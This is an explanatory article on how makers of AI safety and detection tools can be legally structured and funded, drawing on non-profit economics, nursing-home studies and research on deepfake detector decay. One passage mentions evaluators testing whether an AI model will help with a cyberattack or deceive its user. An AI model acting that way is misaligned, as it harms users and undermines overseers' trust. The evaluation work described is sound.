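# Non-profit and commercial structures for AI safety and detection tools: how the work is paid for and kept going

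## What are AI safety and detection tools, and what legal forms can their makers take?

AI safety and detection tools are programs and tests for recognising fake or illegal media and checking how AI systems behave. A newsroom might run a video through one to see whether a politician really said the words in it. An AI developer might bring in outside testers to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks. Charities, start-ups, large technology companies and universities all build such tools, sometimes for the same users.

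A founder has to pick a legal form early, usually before knowing who will pay. The choice determines who has final say over the tool, which kinds of money can come in, and who ends up with the code if the work stops. Charitably minded founders tend to pick a non-profit by default, according to Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay by Carol N and Austin (2026). Manifund, itself a non-profit that channels donations to projects, would rather they asked who benefits from the work and whether any of those people can pay. The answers vary a good deal between safety tools.

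### The tools and who could pay for them

Media detectors estimate whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI system, or whether someone has altered it. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary viewers want these tools but mostly have little money to spend on them. Banks that verify customers by video and insurers that receive photographs of damage have budgets. Pangram charges for its detector of AI-written text, while the non-profit TrueMedia offered its deepfake detector for free until it closed.

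Tools for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly work by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, or by using a trained classifier to flag images that nobody has catalogued yet. Makers can't sell these tools to the children they protect, but they can sell them to online platforms, as Thorn, a US non-profit, does.

Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack or deceive its user. The outside organisations that run them, known as evaluators, include METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit and later set up a company. AI developers are the obvious customers, but governments and the public also rely on the results and have reason to be wary of a tester paid by the developer. Manifund is enthusiastic about earning revenue, but it advises would-be watchdogs of AI labs not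 to take the labs' money.

Moderation and monitoring software runs all the time. Moderation programs scan posts, images or a chatbot's answers and flag whatever breaks a platform's rules. Agent monitors track the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and raise an alarm or stop the agent. Large platforms and businesses that run agents can pay for this, and companies such as Gray Swan already sell them safety services. A small forum with volunteer moderators cannot pay, so ROOST, a non-profit backed by technology companies, offers open-source safety software.

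Two terms from economics help explain these differences. A product is excludable if its maker can keep people who have not paid from using it. A detector behind a login is excludable until its maker publishes the code and the trained model. A public good is something that it is hard to keep people from using and that one person's use does not use up, such as a published finding that a certain model can help design a weapon. A free online detector is not quite a public good, because every check takes computing time and the operator could shut the service off.

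According to Manifund, companies earn money only from "excludable goods for users who can pay". A single tool may also benefit people who don't pay for it. The maker of a deepfake detector can charge a bank that uses it to protect its accounts, but if the same detector exposes a forged recording before an election, millions of people who have never heard of the product benefit too.

### The legal forms

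A tool-maker in the United States can choose from five main arrangements. The table also includes the community interest company, a British form between a charity and a company.

| Form | Who controls it | What it may do with a surplus | Can it sell shares? | Assets on closure or conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Directors, whom shareholders elect | Reinvest it or pay it to shareholders | Yes | Shareholders take what remains after debts |
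| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Directors, whom shareholders elect | Reinvest it or pay it to shareholders | Yes | Shareholders take what remains after debts |
| Charity | A board that usually chooses its own successors | Spend or save it for the mission | No | Everything stays in charitable or public use |
| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor's board, in the commonest version | Spend or save it for charitable purposes | No | The sponsor owns them; the contract governs any exit |
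| Non-profit that owns a company | The non-profit's board, through its power over the company's directors | The company may pay dividends; the non-profit must keep its part in the mission | The company can, the non-profit cannot | The non-profit's part stays charitable; other shareholders take theirs |
| Community interest company (UK) | Directors, under a regulator's eye | Pay up to 35% of profits to private shareholders | Yes, if it has share capital | Shareholders get their capital back; the rest stays in community use |

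An ordinary company has the most freedom to raise money but gives a mission the least protection. Its directors have some leeway to put safety ahead of profit, because courts defer to their business judgement. But where the two plainly conflict, the norm in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, is to maximise shareholders' returns (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, 2024). Founders who hold most of the votes can run the company as they like, but each sale of shares to investors weakens their control.

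A PBC is also a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This balancing duty is weakly enforced. Directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over it, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its own rules require it.

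A deepfake-detection public benefit corporation (PBC) could end its free service for journalists, and they could not use the PBC statute to stop it. The statute also doesn't restrict dividends or lock up the company's assets. An existing company becomes a PBC by amending its charter, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook, and the statute requires no special vote to drop the status. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded that a company could use the public benefit as a pretext and that the legal form would do little to hinder it. Manifund is somewhat more positive. It says PBC status helps shield directors from investors' pressure, but calls the form "definitely not sufficient".

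A charity has no shareholders, and although it may earn a surplus, it may not pay it out to the people who control it. This rule, called the non-distribution constraint, sets the form apart. In the United States, an organisation becomes a non-profit by incorporating under state law and applies separately for tax exemption to the IRS, the federal tax authority. Most tool-makers would seek exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which generally lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income.

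The IRS enforces this through two limits. Inurement means that an insider, such as a director or key employee, takes some of the charity's income or misuses its assets, and any amount can endanger the exemption. Private benefit also covers outsiders, but it has to be substantial. According to the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit*, a charity must not operate for the benefit of its creator, the creator's family or companies that they control. A charity that let its director's own start-up use its detector for free could therefore put its exemption at risk, even if the use was worth little. Reasonable salaries are allowed, which leaves a loophole. Holmen (2012) quotes the economist Henry Hansmann's 1980 warning that non-profits may pass earnings out through "inflated salaries" and perks.

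The constraint still applies when a charity closes. Under the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity that dissolves must leave its assets to an exempt purpose or to government for a public purpose, so the founders of a detection charity cannot keep its code and training data. They could sell them to a company at a fair price, but the proceeds would have to be used for charitable purposes. Turning the charity itself into a company is even harder, and in Delaware a non-profit without shares may not merge with a PBC.

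Section 501(c)(3) covers organisations that test for public safety, but the IRS does not let donors deduct gifts to them, so an AI evaluator should take care over how it describes its purpose. A charity that relies on one rich donor also risks becoming a private foundation, which faces extra taxes and reporting rules. This happens if, from its sixth year on, the charity cannot show broad public support for two years running.

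### What a charity may earn

A non-profit can charge for its work and end the year with money left over. About half of US non-profits' revenue comes from fees for goods and services, and another 30% from governments that buy services, according to National Center for Charitable Statistics figures cited by The Grantsmanship Center (2021). Selling is therefore normal for non-profits, but hospitals and universities account for a large share of totals like these, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a small software charity could sell.

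A charity pays no tax on income from a business that is substantially related to its exempt purpose, according to the IRS's *Unrelated business income*. Under the definition in the IRS's *Unrelated business income defined*, it does owe tax on income from a trade or business that it carries on regularly and that is not substantially related to that purpose. Spending the profit on the mission does not make an activity related. Congress adopted the tax mainly to stop charities from competing unfairly with businesses that pay tax, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

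If a charity that builds CSAM classifiers charges platforms to use them, the income should be exempt from tax, because the sales put the classifiers where they can find abuse images. If its engineers also spend part of every year tuning a retailer's advertising software, the charity owes tax on that profit at the regular corporate rates described by the law firm Adler & Colvin. At the federal rate of 21%, it would owe $21,000 on a profit of $100,000. The tax treatment of licensing a deepfake detector to insurers for fraud checks is less clear, and a charity that planned to rely on such sales would want legal advice first.

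A charity can lose its exemption altogether if it does too much unrelated business, though there is no fixed threshold. Hurwit & Associates, another law firm, suggests that a charity review its position carefully once unrelated income passes 20% of gross income, and warns that above 50% it may struggle to persuade the IRS that it is still mainly a charity. The firm's remedy is to move the business into a separate company.

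### Sponsors, subsidiaries and a British alternative

A small project can also receive tax-deductible gifts through an existing charity, called a fiscal sponsor, which answers to the IRS for how the money is spent. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common versions. In the comprehensive version, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, its staff become the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor typically keeps 10–15% of donations. In the lighter version, the project remains a separate organisation that runs its own affairs and receives grants from the sponsor, which charges a fee of 4–9%.

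For a project that receives $1 million a year in donations, comprehensive sponsorship costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, which may still be cheaper than hiring people to do the accounts, payroll and tax filings. The larger drawback is that the founder gives the sponsor's board legal authority over the project, according to Business Law Today. The sponsor also owns the project's assets, so a team that trains a detector under this arrangement does not own it and could lose it if the sponsor ran into financial trouble. The best time for the team and the sponsor to agree on who keeps the model and the data after a split is before they sign.

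A charity that outgrows the legal limits on its activities can set up a company that it owns. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, did this in August 2005 when it created the Mozilla Corporation, a wholly owned, taxable subsidiary that could do business like any other company. Announcing the change, Baker (2005) explained that non-profit law suited museums and universities better than a distributor of consumer software, and that the foundation could not easily tell which commercial relationships it was free to enter.

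OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went further and let in outside investors. It started as a non-profit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised the business as a PBC in October 2025. At that point the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because special voting rights let it alone appoint the directors and replace them at any time. It would keep that power even if it sold its stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

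Delaware's attorney general also secured a condition that the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. How much protection this gives depends on who sits on the boards of the company and the Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment, found that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. A valuable stake is also not the same as cash available for grants. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, while its grants that year came to about $41 million.

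Legal scholars now study arrangements like this in their own right. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the most prominent early adopters. Anthropic is a PBC in which a trust holds special shares that let it elect some of the directors. Denmark has older experience, as foundations there often own companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein found the Danish evidence mixed but fairly positive, with foundation-owned firms generally performing about as well as ordinary ones, often at somewhat lower risk. However, US tax rules discourage foundations from owning businesses, and a detection start-up with six staff is unlikely to want two boards and two sets of accounts.

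Founders in the UK can get some of the same protection from a single organisation. A community interest company trades like any other limited company, but a reasonable person must be able to see its activities as benefiting the community, and it has a permanent asset lock. Under the *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, which the UK government updated in April 2025, it may transfer assets only if it receives full market value, the recipient also has an asset lock, or the transfer benefits the community. A community interest company with share capital can take private investors, who together may receive up to 35% of its profits. When it closes, they get back only the capital they put in and any unpaid dividend.

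A community interest company can become a charity but never an ordinary company. That rules out the sale of the company or stock-market listing from which venture investors usually make their money, so the form suits a tool with steady customers better than one that needs millions of pounds before its first sale. The regulator does not actively supervise individual companies and relies on annual reports and complaints, according to the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Information Pack* (2026).

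### Legal form, income and price

A tool maker's legal form, its source of funding and whether it charges users are three separate matters. Thorn, for example, is a non-profit that sells its software. Companies can also be funded by charitable money. Surplus, an incubator that Manifund helps to run, offers software start-ups $100,000 and reminds them that charities may invest in companies and buy from them.

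A maker's legal form does not determine whether it charges for its tools either. The Mozilla Corporation is a taxable company, yet it gives Firefox away and publishes the code, earning most of its income from search engines that pay for a place in the browser. A free tool may still be closed. Microsoft, an ordinary company, lets qualifying organisations use PhotoDNA, its program for recognising known abuse images, without charge, but has not released the code as open source. Users of such a tool depend on its owner continuing to provide it. If the code is open, someone else can take the tool over, provided they can find the money to run it.

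## Why would a non-profit be better placed than a company to build them?

A company can raise money, hire engineers and sell software, so a founder who gives up the right to profits needs a good reason. Economists looking for such reasons have mostly studied hospitals, schools and nursing homes. As with these services, many people benefit from detectors without paying for them, and those who do pay often can't tell how good the product is.

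### Benefits that nobody can charge for

A company can't bill every voter who benefits when a detector exposes a forged recording. The usual remedy is for the government to pay. Burton Weisbrod, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, asked why governments so often leave part of such a job undone. In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), published as a book chapter in 1975, he imagined seven voters who all pay the same tax for each unit of a public good. Under majority rule, the government provides the amount the middle voter wants. Three of the others would rather pay less and have less, and the remaining three would pay for more.

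Voters who want more of a public good can buy a private substitute. A shipowner who wants more lighthouses can install radar, and a householder who wants more police can buy locks or a guard dog. These substitutes give the buyer more control but benefit others less, because a buyer who pays the whole cost has little reason to consider the neighbours. Weisbrod hypothesised that dissatisfied voters also set up non-profits, which supply more of the public good itself.

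Deepfake detection fits this account fairly well. A bank can buy a detector tuned to its own video calls, but that protects hardly anyone else. Journalists and election officials may want a public service for exposing forgeries, but most taxpayers may not yet care enough for a government to fund one. For this reason, Weisbrod expected non-profits to supply new public goods before governments did. He pointed to sixteenth-century England, where private philanthropists paid for schools, free roads, fire-fighting equipment and harbour cleaning.

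Weisbrod also compared American hospitals. Among those with fewer than 50 beds in 1969, 80.3% of public hospitals and 78.5% of non-profit ones had an emergency department, compared with 58.7% of for-profit ones. An emergency department benefits people who may never use it, so he expected for-profit hospitals to be less likely to have one. His attempt to explain the size of government by population diversity was less convincing. It used only 24 observations for 13 explanatory variables, and two of his six measures of diversity had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

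The argument explains why customers and taxpayers might not fund a public detector, but a non-profit has the same trouble getting people to pay. A newsroom that can use the detector without donating has little financial reason to donate. Weisbrod therefore called non-profits a "second best" solution that depends on social pressure and the satisfaction of giving. The argument also doesn't explain why donors should prefer a charity, since they could pay a company to run a free detector if they trusted it to spend the money well.

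### Buyers who cannot check the product

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), still the leading economic account of why non-profits exist, explains them as a response to buyers' difficulty in trusting sellers, which he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) explains that markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and find out whether the seller kept to them. A nursing-home resident may be too frail to judge the care or move elsewhere, and the insurer that often pays the bill has less at stake than the resident. A non-profit home offers some reassurance because its managers can't keep the money they save by providing worse care.

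Someone buying a detector has a similar difficulty. Suppose a newsroom runs 1,000 videos through a detector in a year and the detector flags 40. The editors can investigate those 40 and learn how many were false alarms. They are unlikely to investigate the other 960, so they won't know whether 5 fakes got through or 50. A rival product that flags 60 videos might be more accurate, or it might just raise more false alarms. The newsroom might not notice if the maker skipped an update to save money.

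The platform pays for a CSAM classifier, but the children in the images have the most to lose if it misses them, much as a nursing-home resident has more at stake than the insurer paying for the care. Each flag also gives the platform's moderators more work, so a platform that cares mainly about costs may not complain if the classifier flags too little.

Donors are in the weakest position because they usually don't use what they pay for. Someone who gives $10,000 towards a free detector for foreign journalists cannot easily tell whether the money improved the detector or went to the owner. Hansmann stressed in a reply to a critic that contract failure is much weaker for the services that non-profits typically sell than for those that donations support. On this reasoning, the case for non-profit status is stronger for a free detector funded by donations than for one that banks license.

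Hwang and Lund doubt that contract failure fully explains why founders choose non-profit structures. Charitable foundations own or control businesses whose products are easy to judge, including the car-parts maker Mahle, IKEA and the chocolate maker Hershey. These cases show that founders have other reasons for choosing such structures, but non-profit status may still help where quality is hidden. Hwang and Lund's explanation is that a sincere purpose gives managers direction and motivates staff, so the organisation can run without shareholder oversight. Their examples include Anthropic, a PBC, so a tool-maker may not need to be a charity to get this benefit.

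### A founder who gives up the profits

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns Hansmann's idea into a small mathematical model. In the model, even an entirely selfish founder who gets no tax advantage from non-profit status can be better off choosing it.

The founder first picks a legal form. Buyers then pay in advance, and only afterwards does the founder decide how good a product to deliver. A one-year licence for a detector works much like this. The customer pays in January, and over the following months the maker decides how much to spend on examples of new fakes. Even a customer who suspects that the maker is cutting back could not prove it in court. Buyers know this, so they pay according to the quality they expect:

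P = z − m(q* − q̂)

Here P is the price, q* is the promised quality and q̂ is the quality buyers expect. Buyers would pay z if they expected the maker to deliver q*, and the price falls by m for each unit of quality they expect to be missing.

Delivering quality q costs c(q), and each further unit of quality costs more than the last. The founder also suffers a personal loss of b, such as a bad conscience or a damaged reputation, for every unit by which the product falls short. A founder who owns the company keeps whatever is left of the price after costs, so a small cut in quality saves them the marginal cost, c′(q), per unit but adds a personal loss of b. They therefore keep cutting quality until c′(q) = b.

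Under the non-distribution constraint, a non-profit's founder can only spend the surplus on perks, such as a nicer office or longer holidays. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that a dollar of perks is worth only d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1. The founder therefore gains only d × c′(q) from cutting quality, while the personal cost is still b, and stops cutting at c′(q) = b/d. Because b/d is larger than b, the non-profit delivers higher quality, even though its founder is no more virtuous than the company's.

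For example, suppose the cost is q²/2, so the marginal cost is q. Suppose also that b = 1, d = 0.5, the promised quality is 2, and buyers will pay 8 for a product they expect to meet the promise. The company then delivers a quality of 1 and the non-profit a quality of 2, and buyers foresee both.

| | Company | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of delivering it | 0.5 | 2 |
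| Founder's personal cost of falling short | 1 | 0 |
| Price if m = 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Founder's payoff if m = 4 | 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3 |
| Price if m = 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Founder's payoff if m = 2 | 6 − 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 | 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3 |

When m is 4, buyers' distrust halves the company's price, and the founder does better with a non-profit even though half the value of its surplus is lost on perks. When m is 2, distrust costs the company less, and the founder does better with a company. The founder does equally well with either form when m is 3.5. The paper's Proposition 2(A) states this result backwards, but the explanation beneath it and the appendix proof make clear that a high m favours the non-profit.

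So m measures how much buyers will pay for quality they cannot check. It might be high for an insurer that could lose a large sum to one forged photograph, and low for a website that only wants fewer fake reviews. But m doesn't measure how much accuracy matters to society. A local newspaper may badly need a reliable detector but have almost nothing to spend on one. The basic model therefore suits a non-profit that sells its software, as Thorn does, better than one that gives its software away.

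Changing the other numbers helps the company in some cases. If buyers would pay 10 instead of 8 for the promised quality, the payoffs at m = 4 become 4.5 for the company and 4 for the non-profit, because the non-profit now has more surplus to waste on perks. Lucrative markets should therefore attract companies. A company founder who cares twice as much about quality, with b = 2, would deliver the full quality of 2 without any legal restraint, but buyers have to know this about the founder. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have reassured everyone even if she had run a for-profit firm, but most software founders don't have such a strong reputation.

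The non-profit's advantage also shrinks if its founder can turn the surplus into something almost as good as cash, such as an inflated salary. With d = 0.9, the non-profit's quality is about 1.1, barely above the company's. The commitment fails if the founder can collect money as a non-profit, then convert to a company and keep the gains. Glaeser and Shleifer thought the legal limits on conversion made the commitment fairly credible, although they acknowledged some abuses.

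Glaeser and Shleifer's case for the non-profit became stronger when they added donors to their model. A general gift to a company goes to its owner and doesn't change the owner's choice of quality. The same gift to a non-profit can raise quality, because a founder who already has plenty of perks gains less from lowering quality to fund more of them. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that needing donations is probably the most important reason to choose non-profit status. In their model, donors also give one dollar less for each dollar of other income, which is a problem for a detection charity that hopes to add sales to its donations.

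*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects the theory's central claim that non-profits have less reason to cheat. It argues that managers in both kinds of organisation want leisure as well as income, and that poor quality takes less effort as well as less money. In the worked example, if quality takes the founder's own evenings and weekends rather than the organisation's cash, the factor d no longer discounts the saving, so the non-profit's founder stops at a quality of 1, just like the company's. Non-profit status may stop a founder from saving on data and computing, but it does little about a team that won't make the effort to investigate a strange error.

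The same article also disputes that non-profit status signals quality to buyers, since untrustworthy and inefficient providers can adopt it at even lower cost. Its abstract reports no measurements of quality, so the argument is theoretical, as is the model it criticizes.

### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing home residents have the kind of difficulty that Hansmann described, and researchers have compared for-profit and non-profit homes many times. The largest comparison, a 2009 meta-analysis by Comondore and colleagues, covered 82 studies. According to *A Methodological Quality Evaluation of Meta-Analyses on Nursing Home Research*, the meta-analysis combined results with a random-effects model, which allows the true difference to vary from study to study.

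The main results appear in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a 2016 article in *PLOS Medicine*. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two kinds of home.

| Outcome | Non-profit relative to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
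| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Non-profit homes did better on all four outcomes, but the intervals for restraints and inspection faults include 1, so chance could explain those two differences. Every statistically significant measure of quality favoured non-profits in 40 of the 82 studies and for-profits in three. The rest had mixed results or no significant ones. The pattern favours non-profits, but the differences are modest, and a family could learn little about a home from its ownership alone.

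Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes*, used the inspections that German law requires for every home. Of the 10,168 homes, 41% were for-profit. These had lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less on average. *Where’s the evidence?*, a review of economic studies of aged care, found six that compared for-profit homes with other types, and in all six the for-profits had the lowest costs. Some of the quality gap may reflect how much money a home has to spend, and residents with a fixed budget might not get better care by choosing a non-profit.

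Nobody assigned these homes to owners at random. Non-profits may attract different residents or open in different places, and statistical adjustments cannot remove every such difference. There is also no agreed best measure of nursing-home quality. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that if quality is too well hidden for a buyer to prove in court, a researcher will probably struggle to measure it too. Comparisons like these could therefore miss the differences their model describes. One of their examples is an older finding that for-profit homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep residents quiet, and a visitor might mistake that quiet for good care.

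Nursing homes are very different from detection software. A frail resident can't easily move, whereas a newsroom can run the same video through a second detector within minutes, which should keep companies that sell detectors more honest. But a resident's family may see a bedsore, while a newsroom may never learn that it broadcast a fake. The nursing-home results make it plausible that non-profit status protects quality to some degree, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be for a detector.

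Ownership may also affect whether a provider survives. Hwang and Lund cite a 2025 study by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios in which 0.9% of US for-profit hospitals closed each year, while the rate for non-profits was 0.7 percentage points lower. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a tool to last, but hospitals have patients and insurers who pay for their services, and a detection charity with two grants is much less secure.

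### Donors, weak pressure and capital

A non-profit has no shareholders to please, but it may still have to please donors. Ira Mark Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) criticised Hansmann for treating donors and customers alike, and separated non-profits that serve donors' needs from those that serve their customers'. A non-profit that gives away a detector is in the first group. Its donors may want a launch before an election and good press coverage, while the journalists who use the detector would prefer a year spent reducing false alarms. If the detector disappoints the journalists, they have no subscription to cancel, as paying customers would. They can only stop using it, and the donors may not notice.

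Non-profits also face less pressure to improve. According to *Agents Without Principals*, an organisation without shareholders can become inefficient or use income from one activity to subsidise another that its patrons would not choose to fund. The waste could cost patrons more than a company's profit would have. Public oversight doesn't replace pressure from shareholders, because state attorneys general are limited in what they can do and the IRS is mainly concerned with tax rules.

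When the charitable trust that controls Hershey said in the early 2000s that it was considering a sale, the company's share price rose 25% in a day. The trust then negotiated a price 42% above the market price, but it abandoned the sale after a local outcry. The rise suggests that investors expected other owners to get more out of the business. Part of it was probably the premium that any takeover brings, though, so it isn't a clean measure of waste under the trust.

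Raising capital is a more practical problem for a non-profit building a new tool. Suppose the first usable version of a detector costs $2 million in data, computing and salaries. A company can raise the money by selling investors a share of its future profits. A non-profit cannot, and lenders will hesitate if all it owns is code and a trained model, so it must find donors to give the $2 million. Hansmann recognised this weakness and suggested that tax exemption could partly make up for it by letting non-profits keep more of their surplus. But the exemption doesn't help a new non-profit that has no surplus yet, as it would an established hospital.

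A non-profit may have less reason than a company to let quality slip, but it may still build a worse detector because it cannot afford to build a better one. Where customers have money and the product needs heavy investment before its first sale, the company's access to capital could easily matter more than the non-profit's weaker incentive to lower quality.

### Tests and warranties as substitutes

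The argument from trust depends on buyers being unable to judge quality, so anything that helps them judge it weakens the case for non-profit status. Hwang and Lund make this point about American universities. Hansmann thought parents relied on non-profit status because they could not judge a complex service such as a college education, but parents can now learn a good deal about it from rankings and advisers. Glaeser and Shleifer also list certification, reputation and competition as alternatives to the non-profit form.

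In their model, a company that could prove it would deliver the promised quality of 2 could charge 8, spend 2 and leave its founder with 6. That is twice the non-profit founder's payoff of 3, because the company's founder can take the surplus in cash. The company could spend up to 3 on tests or guarantees and still leave its founder at least as well off as the non-profit's.

A warranty is one way to make a company's promise to update its detector believable. Suppose the company agrees to pay a bank $50,000 for every fake the detector misses, and skipping updates would save the company $200,000 a year. If the bank discovers every miss, four extra misses would wipe out the saving. If it discovers only one in five, it would take twenty. Such a contract suits banks fairly well, since customers tend to complain when money is stolen from their accounts. It would work poorly for a newsroom, which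 may never learn of a miss and could argue with the company for months over whether a disputed recording was fake.

Published benchmarks, which test several detectors on the same files, can help buyers who would never discover the errors themselves. They also let a small company with no reputation show that its product works. But a benchmark measures only the version the tester received, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model sellers are tempted to cut corners after the sale. A detector that scored well in January may perform poorly in October if its maker has stopped updating it and the fakes have changed. Testers would need to repeat the tests with new files that makers have not seen, and to check the version customers use.

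Buyers who rely on tests of detection tools have to trust the tester. Glaeser and Shleifer discuss diamonds, which companies sell without needing non-profit status, even though most customers can't judge their quality. The Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the stones, is a non-profit, presumably in part to assure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. Detection could develop the same way, with companies competing to build the tools and a non-profit testing them, provided the tester's income doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

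## Why does a detection tool cost money every year after it is built?

A detector learns from the fakes that existed when its maker trained it. New generators, the programs that produce fakes, leave different traces, so the detector starts to miss their fakes. This loss of accuracy is known as detector decay, and it means the maker has to keep collecting examples, retraining and testing for as long as anyone relies on the tool.

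### What a detector learns

Engineers train a detector by giving a neural network many files labelled real or fake and adjusting its internal settings until its outputs match the labels. They don't specify what to look for, so the network learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, many of them too faint for a person to see.

Some of the patterns come from the decoder in an image generator. Most generators compose a picture in a compressed form, which the decoder then expands into pixels, leaving slight regularities in every picture. Compressing such a picture and expanding it again with the same decoder barely changes it, whereas a real photograph changes more.

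*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) used this difference to measure how specific the traces are to one decoder. With the exact decoder, the test caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, while wrongly flagging 5% of real photographs. With a near-identical decoder, it caught only 7–42%. The test relies on a single trace by design. Many detectors combine several, so an update to a generator should reduce their accuracy less abruptly.

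The same thing happens with video. For *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute trained a detector on DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos first released in August 2024. The detector caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version's test videos, but 64.2% in a second version from April 2025, whose fakes were made with newer tools. About half the fakes in the new test set were avatars, which are videos made from a single photograph, and the first version had none. Part of the drop therefore comes from a new kind of fake rather than improvements in the old kinds.

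When Richings and colleagues retrained the same design on the newer videos, it caught 99.2% of the new fakes, so the design still worked once it had new data. The best results required videos of at least 100 people, and each person in DeepSpeak appears in dozens of videos. With much less material, adapting the old detector worked better than starting again from a general image-recognition model.

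In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 simulations in which detectors were given seven years of datasets in order of release. On datasets released later than those a detector had already been given, the average AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real items, was about 0.5. A perfect score is 1.0, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The test was severe because the networks were small enough to run on a phone and the datasets ranged from face-swap videos to wholly generated pictures.

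Updating a detector with only the newest material was about 155 times faster than retraining it on everything, but left it somewhat less accurate. For one of the networks, full retraining gave an AUC of 0.871 and the best quick method gave 0.852. The crudest quick method, which did nothing to stop the network from forgetting older fakes, scored 0.593 with the same amount of new material. A maker can save on computing this way, but it still needs new examples and someone to check that the updated detector catches old fakes.

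A generator's age matters less to a detector's reliability than how unfamiliar the generator is. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) covers 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. The newer ones were somewhat harder to detect, but release date had no significant effect on the reliability of a detector's confidence scores after accounting for how well the detector handled each generator. With only 21 generators, the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a maker should retrain when unfamiliar fakes appear rather than on a fixed yearly schedule, so someone has to keep watching for them.

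### How sharing a file hides the evidence

A fake usually reaches a journalist after someone has posted, copied and reposted it. JPEG, the common image format, saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. The traces that an image generator leaves are often in that detail, and *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with LoRA-based Pairwise Training* (2026) describes JPEG compression as a filter that erases them. Resizing does similar damage because it blends neighbouring pixels.

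In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and fake images to each of three social networks and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank images to 720 pixels wide and X to 1,200, while Telegram limited their height to 800. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide therefore keeps about 3% of its pixels on Facebook. All three networks also compressed the images, and Facebook varied the amount of compression from image to image.

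In Pandey's experiments, a single resize and re-save, or a mild blur, cut the share of fakes that trained detectors caught by 19–27 percentage points. A detector that relied more on the content of the picture lost at most 8 points. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that combines five detectors. The 106 images that the system misjudged, out of 2,000, had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the rest.

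Makers can prepare a detector for this by training it on compressed copies. But Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that social networks often change how they process images, so a detector may need an update even when the generators stay the same.

### Fakes that people really shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, much of it from users of TrueMedia's free detector. The collection spans 88 websites and 52 languages. The researchers labelled files by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out those they could not classify.

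| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of material | 45 hours | 56.5 hours | 1,975 |
| Average fall in AUC for open-source detectors, compared with older tests | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Best open-source accuracy after retraining on part of the collection | 75% | 86% | 69% |
| Best commercial accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |
| Best commercial AUC | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

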